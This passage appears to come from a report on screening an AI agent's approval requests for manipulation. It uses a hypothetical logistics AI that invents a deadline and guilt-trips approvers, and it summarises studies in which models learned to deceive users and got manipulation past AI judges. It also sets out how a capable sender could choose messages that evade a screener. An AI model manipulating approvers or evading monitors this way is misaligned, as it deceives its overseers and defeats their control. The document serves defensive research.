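Another reviewer helps only if that person knows something the first approvers don't. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer sent 10 of the agent's 18 actions to the user. These included all 7 oversteps, but users approved almost half of them. These users had the same descriptions as people who ruled on every action, and they did no better. The logistics company's second reviewer should therefore have the carriers' terms and the lawyers' files. With 500 false flags a year at $50 each, this second review would cost $25,000 a year.

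### Whether warnings work

The most encouraging evidence for warnings comes from Smith and colleagues, who had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, then tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants who opened a tagged reply saw the phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, an explanation of it and the hidden motive it might serve.

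Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale. With it they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

Before each reply, the chatbot itself had to choose a tactic and a motive, or neither, and DISARM displayed the choice as the label. Smith and colleagues did this to test disclosure separately from a detector's accuracy. They had also tried a language model that read only the text, but its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what warnings can do with almost perfect labels, which no screener will have.

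Smith and colleagues had every participant talk to a manipulative chatbot, so distrusting it was always right. They did not test false flags or an honest adviser. DISARM made participants trust the chatbot much less. On seven-point scales, they rated its good intentions at 5.0 without DISARM and 3.5 with it, and its ethics at 4.6 and 2.8. Their intention to act on its advice differed less, at 4.2 and 3.2. People who saw the warnings also became less likely to believe that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart. An honest AI that the screener wrongly flagged might lose as much trust, but nobody has measured this.

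Four other experiments tested simpler warnings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used a chatbot to argue people out of conspiracy theories. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side.

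| Study | Warning | The AI's influence without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | A card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal | Opinions moved 12.6 points, then 6.3 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Notice that the chatbot would promote some books, and "Sponsored" labels on them | 61.2% chose a promoted book, then 55.5% (not significant) |
| Costello and colleagues | Notice that the AI would try to change their minds | Belief fell 10.9 points, then 9.1 (no detectable difference) |
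| Ibrahim and colleagues | A banner saying the chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong | No reliable change |

Some of these null results are weak. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only a warning that removed more than half of the chatbot's effect, and Salvi and colleagues' data are compatible with a drop of about 12 points. Ibrahim and colleagues tested enough people that anything larger than a small effect is unlikely. Their warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, but participants remained just as sure they were in the right and were no more willing to reconcile. The researchers conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

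Warnings may work best when they give people a reason to think the advice is bad or its source dishonest. DISARM named a harmful motive, and the UK card revealed an instruction to conceal. A "Sponsored" label gives people less reason for distrust, since a promoted book may be as good as any other. This is a guess, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so they can't say which of them mattered.

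If the guess is right, telling approvers that the AI is trying to persuade them would achieve little, because they already know its messages are meant to get their approval. A better warning would identify a specific fault, such as "The carriers' terms keep offers open for a month, not 24 hours." The head of operations can check that claim and find out if the screener is wrong.

Vague warnings are riskier when they are false. The UK card reduced the chatbot's estimated influence on all 60 policies in the study, whatever the merits of the arguments. It also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and support stronger penalties for it. An honest logistics AI that gave good reasons could lose half its influence in the same way.

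Warnings can also affect how people treat content without one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that marked images in online posts as AI-generated. The labels made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images. People kept relying on the labels when some were wrong. Approvers might likewise read a request less carefully because the screener had passed it.

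### Rewriting the request

Rewriting the AI's messages neutrally would remove the pressure and keep its reasons, but it may not make the AI much less persuasive. In one version of their experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to inform people, not persuade them. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the chatbot was told to persuade. It fell by only 3.8 points when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. The chatbot seems to have persuaded people mostly with facts, which a neutral rewrite would keep.

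A rewrite can even make a message more convincing. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite headlines from a liberal news channel and showed them to conservatives. Replacing charged words with milder ones did not change how much readers trusted the headlines. When the model could also restructure the sentences, readers trusted them more and were more willing to consider the other side's view. This is good for news, but it would also make an approval request that deserved suspicion more credible. The finance director might have noticed a clumsy guilt trip in the original, but the rewrite would remove it.

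Rewriting can also change the facts. Feroz and Kunst told the model to preserve them, but in 24% of comparisons between an original and its milder version, readers thought a factual claim had changed. In one headline, an "attack" on a civil rights law became "criticism" of it, which is a different accusation. The company also shouldn't rely on a model to judge whether rewriting works. When Feroz and Kunst used six models to simulate the readers, the word swaps had a clear effect on the models but none on the real readers.

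Models also don't reliably make text more neutral. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) found that models tended to tone down a persuasive text when asked only to paraphrase it. But in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays added positive and trust-related words, and in one example a model removed mention of the drawbacks of self-driving cars. A model that rewrote an approval request this way would help the sender persuade the approver.

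If the flag is false, a rewrite might turn the story about late insulin into "a delay affecting a healthcare customer", which is accurate but leaves out why the approvers should worry. The company should also keep the original message, because a guilt trip is evidence about the AI that wrote it.

### Adding the case against

Showing approvers the opposing case directly addresses one-sided advocacy, which contains nothing for a screener to flag. The analysts in Anthropic's farming trial seldom asked the agent for the other side. Even with DISARM's warnings on the screen, people asked for a balanced or alternative view in only 5.5% of their messages, so the company should supply the opposing case without being asked.

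There is little direct evidence that this works. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model acted as devil's advocate for groups making risk predictions. The model led the groups to examine the information more carefully and, under some conditions, improved their decisions. People often play this role badly because they struggle to argue for things they don't believe and their colleagues may dislike them for it. A language model avoids at least the second problem. However, the groups in the experiment did not face another AI pressing them to agree.

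The company can do this for every important request, flagged or not, so it would help even when the screener misses something. A false flag also does little harm, since an honest request with good reasons should still convince the approver after a fair reply. The main risk is that a model told to object will always find an objection. Approvers might then refuse good requests or learn to skip the objections. The company could require each objection to cite a record and let the model report that it found nothing serious.

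### Leaving out the AI's prose

A more drastic option is to remove the AI's prose from every request, so that no one has to judge whether it is manipulative. Anthropic's permission classifier works this way. It reads the user's messages and the exact action the coding agent wants to take, but not the agent's messages or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action. It removes the tool output mainly because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions.

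The full classifier had a 0.4% false alarm rate. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool output, it did worse on the overstepping cases. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. It doesn't report how much worse the classifier did, and it added both kinds of text together, so the agent's messages may not be the main cause. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest oversteps but blocked things users had plainly asked for, so the classifier needs the user's requests even if it can do without the agent's account.

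Leaving text out can hide information the classifier needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Removing the agent's arguments doesn't stop the classifier from misreading the user's own words, as when it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

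### What carries over to human approvers

An approver who sees only the action often has too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and people's files, found that 31 of its 290 reports involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, running a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Approvers therefore need information about the consequences from a source other than the agent.

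*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests a way to show approvers how a requested action bears on a user's earlier restriction. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and the prompt doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows. In the proposed design, a separate recorder tracks what the agent actually did. The approver sees the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and one sentence on its combined effect with earlier actions, with links to the evidence. The screen marks any missing evidence and leaves the judgment to the approver.

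Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the new design approved 24.2%. Listing the same facts in time order lowered the rate to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance. Decisions took 33 seconds with the new design and 16 with the conventional prompt, and people found the new design more demanding.

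They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. That difference is only 7 requests out of 120 and may be due to chance, but it would matter if unsafe requests were rare. With 10 unsafe requests in 10,000, approvers would let through about three fewer unsafe requests and refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. This is a reason to use such screens only for decisions like the one about standing authority. The recorder can also miss violations. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 89.2% of them, and an approver would never see the rest.

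### The logistics request as a form

The company could apply the same idea by replacing the AI's message with a fixed form. The AI would choose the authority it wants and could enter an estimate of the savings. Ordinary software would fill in the rest from records that the AI can't edit. In the example below, the two carriers withdrew because they were short of trucks.

| Field | Entry | Source |
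|---|---|---|
| Authority requested | Sign contracts of up to $5 million each without review | The permission that would change |
| Limits | No end date and no cap on the total; ten contracts could commit $50 million | The permission that would change |
| Checks that would end | Human signature and the lawyers' pre-signature check | Signing policy |
| AI's drafting record | Serious mistakes in 3 of 120 contracts: 2.5% by number, 12% by value | Lawyers' files |
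| Time to sign | Nine days on average last quarter | Signing service |
| Offers withdrawn | Two; both carriers said they were short of trucks | Carriers' emails |
| Next deadline | Bidding opens on Monday; offers lapse after 24 hours | Carriers' bidding terms |
| Expected saving | $400,000 a year, not verified | The AI's estimate |
| Smaller options | A $500,000 limit for six months; a deputy who can sign | The company's standard list |

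The form has no room for flattery or a plea about hurt feelings. It also corrects two things that a screener reading the AI's message would have missed. It shows the drafting mistakes by both measures, whether or not the AI would have mentioned them, and it lets the approvers see that faster signing wouldn't have kept the two carriers.

Facts can still sway the approvers, as they did in Costello and colleagues' experiment, but the company now chooses most of those facts. Whoever designs the form therefore has a lot of influence, so the AI shouldn't design it. The AI still decides what to ask for and when. It could ask for $5 million in the hope of getting $2 million, or send the form on the last afternoon of the quarter.

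The approvers would lose the AI's explanation of how the facts fit together. The form shows a nine-day delay and a 24-hour deadline, but not why the AI thinks standing authority is a better answer than a deputy. It has no field for the late insulin delivery, because nobody expected to need one. The AI may have noticed something that no person at the company has, such as several carriers moving to shorter deadlines. The approvers would also never find out that the AI was willing to invent a deadline.

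Adding a box for "other reasons" would restore some of what the approvers lose, but it would also let persuasion back in. As a compromise, each approver could record a provisional decision from the form alone before opening the AI's message. This is weak protection, because analysts in the farming trial who had already stated a preference still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it. But someone could use the log to find decisions that changed after the approver read the message, and check whether the message had added a fact or only an argument.

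## Screening a more capable AI that knows it is screened

Most of the error rates so far come from AIs that had no reason to account for a screener. The assistants that Jiang and colleagues studied were trying to sell things to customers, and the detectors came later. The logistics AI may differ in three ways. It may be better at writing manipulative messages than the screener is at detecting them, it may know that the screener exists, and its training may have favoured messages that pass screening. Each of these problems can arise without the others, though people tend to treat them as one.

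### Capability gap, awareness and selection pressure

A capability gap is the amount by which the sender's ability exceeds that of the screener and the approvers. It can arise from cost. A screener has to read everything, so the company may rent the strongest available model to run its logistics and a small, cheap one to check the messages. The relevant ability is specific to the task, so a model that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily better at swaying a finance director.

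Awareness of screening comes in degrees. The AI may know only that a screener exists, it may know what the screener looks for, or it may be able to predict the verdict on a given message. Even a weak model is aware of the screener if its instructions mention it.

Selection pressure is any process that favours messages that pass the screener. Training is one such process if the developer rewards the model for getting requests approved. Repeated attempts have the same effect, as does a company testing ten versions of its AI's instructions and keeping the one that draws the fewest flags. The AI doesn't have to know anything about the screener, just as insects become resistant to a pesticide without understanding it.

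### The best message that passes

A simple model connects the three. Let *a*(*m*) be the chance that the approvers agree when they read message *m*, and *s*(*m*) the screener's score for it. The screener flags anything above a threshold *t*, and a flagged request fails. A sender that wants approval and can predict both numbers will choose

the message with the highest *a*(*m*) among those with *s*(*m*) ≤ *t*

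The success rate of a more capable AI that knows it is screened depends on the most persuasive message it can get past the screener, so the screener's average miss rate is a poor guide to that success rate. Suppose the screener catches 99 out of 100 manipulative versions of a request. The screener works very well against a sender that picks a version at random, but it gives almost no protection against a sender that can identify the missed version, if that version is about as persuasive as the others.

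In this model, a more capable sender has more messages to choose from and makes better predictions. A sender that knows it is screened also knows there is a limit to work within. Selection pressure can lead to the same message without any prediction, because it discards whatever fails.

Suppose approvers should refuse a certain kind of request but approve it 80% of the time when the AI manipulates them, 70% when it argues honestly, and 50% when they see only the facts. These rates are invented, but the experiments on hidden goals and honest advocacy make their order plausible.

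| Arrangement | Most persuasive message left | Wrong approvals per 100 bad requests |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | Manipulative | 80 |
| Perfect screener | Honest advocacy | 70 |
| Fixed form | Bare facts | 50 |

Of the 80 wrong approvals per 100, a perfect screener prevents 10 and a fixed form prevents 30. A real screener facing this sender would prevent between 0 and 10, however much its detection improved. The form prevents 20 more than a perfect screener because it also removes the honest arguments.

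The form has a drawback, because it removes the arguments from good requests too. Suppose approvals of good requests also fell by 20 points, and one request in ten was bad. Compared with the perfect screener, the form would prevent 2 wrong approvals in every 100 requests, but also 18 right ones. It would be worth using only if a wrong approval did more than nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That may well be true for standing authority over $5 million contracts, but surely not for booking a truck.

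### What it costs to pass

The model is closely related to strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory about people who change their data to get a better verdict from an algorithm. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant studies it and can then alter his data, at a cost, before he is classified. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he alters his data to gain acceptance whenever doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants its verdict to be correct for Contestant's original data.

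In one example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting pupils on that basis. Books are fairly cheap, so parents buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books in a home stops predicting how well a child will do.

Jury can still do well if she knows roughly what each change costs Contestant. Often the cost is the value of what he ends up with minus the value of what he had, as with the price of the extra books. For costs like this, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes as close as Jury likes to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even getting near the best accuracy is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of the spammers' costs were rough and there was only a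 little gaming.

A screener that judges an approval request by its tone relies on something the sender can change at will, because a language model can easily rephrase a paragraph. Records that the AI can't edit don't have this weakness, which is another reason to check the request's claims against them.

The analogy fails in one respect that favours the company. Buying books that go unread doesn't make a child better at school, but an AI that drops a guilt trip to get past the screener has sent a less manipulative message. The approvers benefit whatever the AI's motive. The screener fails only if the AI replaces the guilt trip with something equally manipulative.

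The company could try to keep the screener's workings secret. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks out, and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a Contestant who has to estimate the classifier from examples. An AI that sends 10,000 requests a year and sees every flag has plenty of examples, so the company might show flags only to the approvers.

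### The pessimistic argument

The argument that screening won't work on a more capable AI has three premises.

1. A sender that is much more capable than the screener can write manipulative messages that the screener doesn't recognise.
2. If the sender knows about the screener, it will send those messages instead of ones that get flagged.
3. Those messages will sway the approvers.

If all three premises are true, screening does little against the AIs that most need it. Each has some plausibility but is open to a serious objection.

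The objection to the first premise is that checking may be easier than writing. Most people can follow a proof they could never have found, and comparing a deadline with the carriers' terms takes no special skill, however capable the AI that wrote the deadline. Results from Jiang and colleagues give this some support. Their best detector, a compact encoder far less capable than the models it screened, separated exploitative pushes from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 85% and 94% for every model that produced enough examples. Google's Gemini models were among the easiest to catch, and small open models from Mistral were the hardest. Models that targeted vulnerable customers more strongly were not noticeably harder to catch, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

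None of those models was trying to get past a detector, so this shows only that general ability doesn't by itself make manipulation undetectable. Checking is also easier only when there is something to check against. To notice that a request leaves out the lawyers' findings, or that a true statement will mislead its reader, a screener may need to understand the situation as well as the sender does. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

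One objection to the second premise is that knowing about the screener may deter the AI from manipulating at all. Suppose again that a flagged request fails, that the screener misses 15% of manipulative messages and flags 5% of honest ones, and that approvers grant 80% of the manipulative requests that pass and 70% of the honest ones. An AI that can't tell which of its messages will pass gets 15% × 80% = 12% of its requests approved if it manipulates and 95% × 70% = 66.5% if it argues honestly. By this calculation, even a poor screener is a good deterrent, because manipulation gets more requests approved only if more than 83% of manipulative messages pass (66.5 ÷ 80).

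The deterrent weakens if the sender can predict the verdicts, because it then sends only messages that will pass. It also weakens if a flag has mild consequences. A warning label doesn't deter the sender if approvers ignore it, and the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no reliable effect on a chatbot's influence. An AI that holds back only because of the screener may also manipulate people where it isn't screened, for example in a phone call with a carrier.

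The third premise leaves out that a message has to influence a person as well as pass the screener. In the spam study, a spammer who deletes the link to malware gets past the filter, but the message no longer serves its purpose. Some manipulation would also stop working if the AI removed its manipulative cues, such as the appeal to guilt in a guilt trip. But the model in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments changed many minds with few such cues, so avoiding them doesn't always make a message much less persuasive.

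The important number is how many messages both pass the screener and sway the approvers. It will be higher if the screener has the same weaknesses as the approvers, so it matters whether persuasion works on AI judges.

### Whether an AI judge can be persuaded

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models score wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive wording to the same solutions, such as praise for the grader or a claim that an expert had checked the work. The scores should not have changed, because the mathematics was the same. All 14 models gave inflated scores in some conditions. The largest average rise was 8%, when an appeal to the grader's consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19.

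The type of appeal made a large difference. The researchers report detailed results for four judges on six problem sets, or 24 combinations. Mentioning the effort behind a solution raised the average score in 23 of them, and appealing to consistency did so in 22, but appealing to pity did so in only 7. Bigger models weren't reliably better at resisting these appeals. Appeals to consistency raised one Qwen model's scores by 1.6% to 3.4% and those of a version five times its size by 3.0% to 5.4%. Instructions meant to counter the persuasion helped only partly.

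These effects are small, and the models are now old. A screener also has an advantage over a maths grader, because a sentence that might bias it is the kind of content it is meant to detect. But a shift of a few per cent can change the verdict on a message near the threshold, and a sender that chooses its wording carefully may send many such messages.

AI judges may resist sympathy better than people do. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Some read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence, and others about one who ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic one. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which followed precedent whichever defendant it read about. Other models mostly did the same. This fits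 the weak effect of pity on the maths graders. An AI screener may therefore be most useful against emotional appeals, which sway people, and less useful against claims that an expert approves or that the approvers have agreed to similar things before.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides the best evidence on the capability gap. Four models wrote arguments for each side of 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Twenty judge set-ups, ranging from small open models to leading commercial ones, then decided the cases. Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so if advocacy had no effect on a judge, each would have won about half the time. The better advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of the time.

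A second test was closer to an approval request, where only the AI argues. Each judge decided a case without arguments, then decided it again after reading GPT-5.1's argument for the other side. Large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reversed their decisions in 7% to 19% of cases, small models in 29% to 86%, and large open models in 74% to 93%. These results are worrying for companies that screen a leading model's messages with a cheap one.

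The worry is limited because these were hard cases without an agreed answer, and a judge that changed its mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Deciding a case is also a different task from spotting manipulation, so a judge might accept an argument and still correctly report that it contains a guilt trip.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% to 18% of cases when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 55% to 66% when the conversation also contained its first verdict and the argument came as a reply. GPT-5.1 showed the reverse pattern, so the result doesn't hold for all models. Still, the company shouldn't let the logistics AI dispute a flag with the screener that raised it. It is safer to give any new explanation to a fresh copy of the screener, along with the original request.

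### Training detectors against AI persuaders

Developers could build a skilled manipulator under controlled conditions and use it to train a detector. Tom Davidson argues for this in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* (2023). One AI, the persuader, learns to convince people of both true and false statements. Another, the detector, warns them when it recognises a technique that works at least as well for falsehoods as for truths. Because the detector flags every such technique it knows, the persuader can succeed with a falsehood only by finding a new one, which the detector then learns. The developer deploys only the detector. If all goes well, it will recognise manipulative techniques before the models it screens discover them.

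Davidson wants the descriptions of these techniques to be clear enough for people to check. A person might not notice that an argument uses the word "important" in two senses, but can confirm it once someone points it out. People could then verify a random sample of the detector's flags. A detector that relied on patterns no human understands might catch more, but nobody could tell whether it still worked in a new setting.

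The proposal also answers part of the pessimistic argument. An AI that knows about the detector will try to avoid techniques it expects the detector to flag. Davidson points out that this may force it to use a less effective technique or deter it from manipulating at all. In the model above, that would lower approvals of bad requests from 80% towards 70%.

He leaves open whether the detector wins. When the persuader is telling the truth, it benefits from using the kinds of argument that work better for truths than for falsehoods, because the detector is less likely to flag them. When it is lying, it has to imitate those arguments. The outcome depends on whether its imitations improve faster than the detector's ability to tell them from honest argument.

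Random checks can also miss rare manipulation. Davidson notes that careful checks on 100 random cases would probably miss an AI that deceives people in 1,000 tasks out of a million. A sample of that size has about a 10% chance of containing even one deception. The request for standing authority might be one message in 10,000, so random checks are very unlikely to include it.

Davidson grants that the approach may achieve little if the most dangerous manipulation is too complicated or too specific to its context. Recognising the subtlest techniques may also require a very capable detector, which might collude with the AI it is watching. One reader objected that the research would give effective techniques to criminals, advertisers and autocrats, and compared it to making viruses more dangerous to study them. That seems a good reason for a developer to keep the list of techniques private, though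 it's hard to train the public to resist a technique without describing it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied to the post that the training needs statements people already know to be true or false. Philosophy has no such list, and people don't clearly understand how to tell good philosophical arguments from manipulative ones. Some tricks may also be specific to philosophy, so training on other subjects wouldn't reveal them. Another reader answered that this was a point in the proposal's favor, because it finds habits of reasoning that work where answers are known and applies them to questions where they aren't. Dai agreed that this might help, but thought philosophical reasoning might be partly a different kind of thinking, which such training wouldn't capture.

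Approval requests include cases that fit each side of this disagreement. A developer could train a detector on thousands of questions with known answers, such as how long the carriers' offers stay open. Whether the company should let an AI sign contracts without review has no known answer, because it depends on how much the company values speed against control. Jiang and colleagues' detectors did worse even on a new kind of customer vulnerability, and going from delivery deadlines to questions about authority is a much larger change.

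### What selection does without any intent

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024) remains the clearest demonstration of selection pressure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug. Some of these users gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage them.

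The model learned this behavior even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It identified those users from what it knew of their backgrounds and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores.

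Williams and colleagues also had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the ones it considered harmful before the model trained on them. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In one setting, the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. Without a filter, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. With a filter, it stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking at all, which was subtler and harder for a judge to recognise as a problem.

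A model can still learn harmful behaviour when a filter catches most harmful conversations. In the therapy setting, the judge detected most of them, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

A small calculation shows how this can happen to the logistics company. Suppose 80 of the AI's first 100 drafts are honest and 20 are manipulative. The screener always catches the tactics in 17 of the 20 and always misses the tactic in the other 3, so its miss rate is 15%. It also flags 5% of honest drafts. Approvers agree to 80% of the manipulative requests they see and 70% of the honest ones. The developer trains the AI on whatever gets approved, so the next round of drafts has the same mix as the last round's approvals.

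No later drafts derive from the 17 that were caught. An honest draft has a 66.5% chance of getting past both the screener and the approvers, while a draft that uses the tactic the screener misses has an 80% chance. The ratio of manipulative to honest drafts therefore grows by about a fifth each round. After 10 rounds, 19% of the drafts are manipulative, and after 20 rounds, 60% are. The screener now misses all the manipulation, so every flag it raises is a false alarm. If the company relied on flags alone, it would conclude that its AI had become honest.

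Real training is messier than this, but Williams and colleagues' result is bad news for the same reason. The pessimistic argument depends on the sender being more capable than the screener and knowing it is screened. In their experiment, selection alone was enough to get manipulation past the judge that filtered the model's conversations, even though the model was probably less capable and had not been told that the judge existed.

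Williams and colleagues simulated their users, which is the main limitation of their study. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The logistics AI poses a greater risk because it writes to the same two people all year and could learn what works on each of them.

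*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later showed another weakness in training on feedback, which is that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can put false information into a model that then repeats it to everyone. It also cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as a sign of the risks of learning from users. Nobody seems to have repeated the filtering experiment with a current model and real approvers.

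The company has more control over selection pressure than over the other two problems. It can ask its supplier not to train on its approvals or on the screener's flags. It can also keep a second screener that isn't used to train the AI or choose between its versions, and run it on a sample of messages that passed the first. In the calculation above, a second screener that detected the missed tactic would reveal the problem within a few rounds.

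### Which tests included which problem

Several experiments, including those above, involve one or two of the three problems. In another, Pfründer and colleagues had a language model reword lies specifically to fool a classifier, so the experiment tested an informed sender.

| Test | Stronger sender? | Informed sender? | Selection pressure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, large models against a compact detector | Partly: told to hide a goal from customers, but not told of a detector | No | Exploitative pushes stayed detectable, at 89% to 90% AUROC |
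| Suttle and Lillis | Yes, when the judge was a small model | No | No | One argument reversed 29% to 86% of small judges' verdicts |
| Hwang and colleagues | No, the researchers wrote the persuasive wording | In effect, since the wording was aimed at the grader | No | Average scores for wrong answers rose by up to 8% |
| Pfründer and colleagues | Probably | Yes | No | The reworded lies showed almost only signs of truthfulness |
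| Williams and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Filtering often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation |

None of these tests includes all three problems, and none measures whether a message that passed a screener then won a person's approval. Davidson's proposal would come closest, because his persuader could be more capable than the detector, would train against it, and would have to convince real people.

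Researchers could add the problems one at a time to the trial of screened and unscreened approvers described earlier. They would start with a sender that doesn't know about the screener, then tell it about the screener, then use a more capable sender, and finally train the sender on the results. At each stage they should count wrong approvals as well as flags. If more messages pass the screener but wrong approvals fall, the screener has made the sender less manipulative. If flags fall but wrong approvals don't, the sender has found a way to mislead approvers that the screener doesn't detect.
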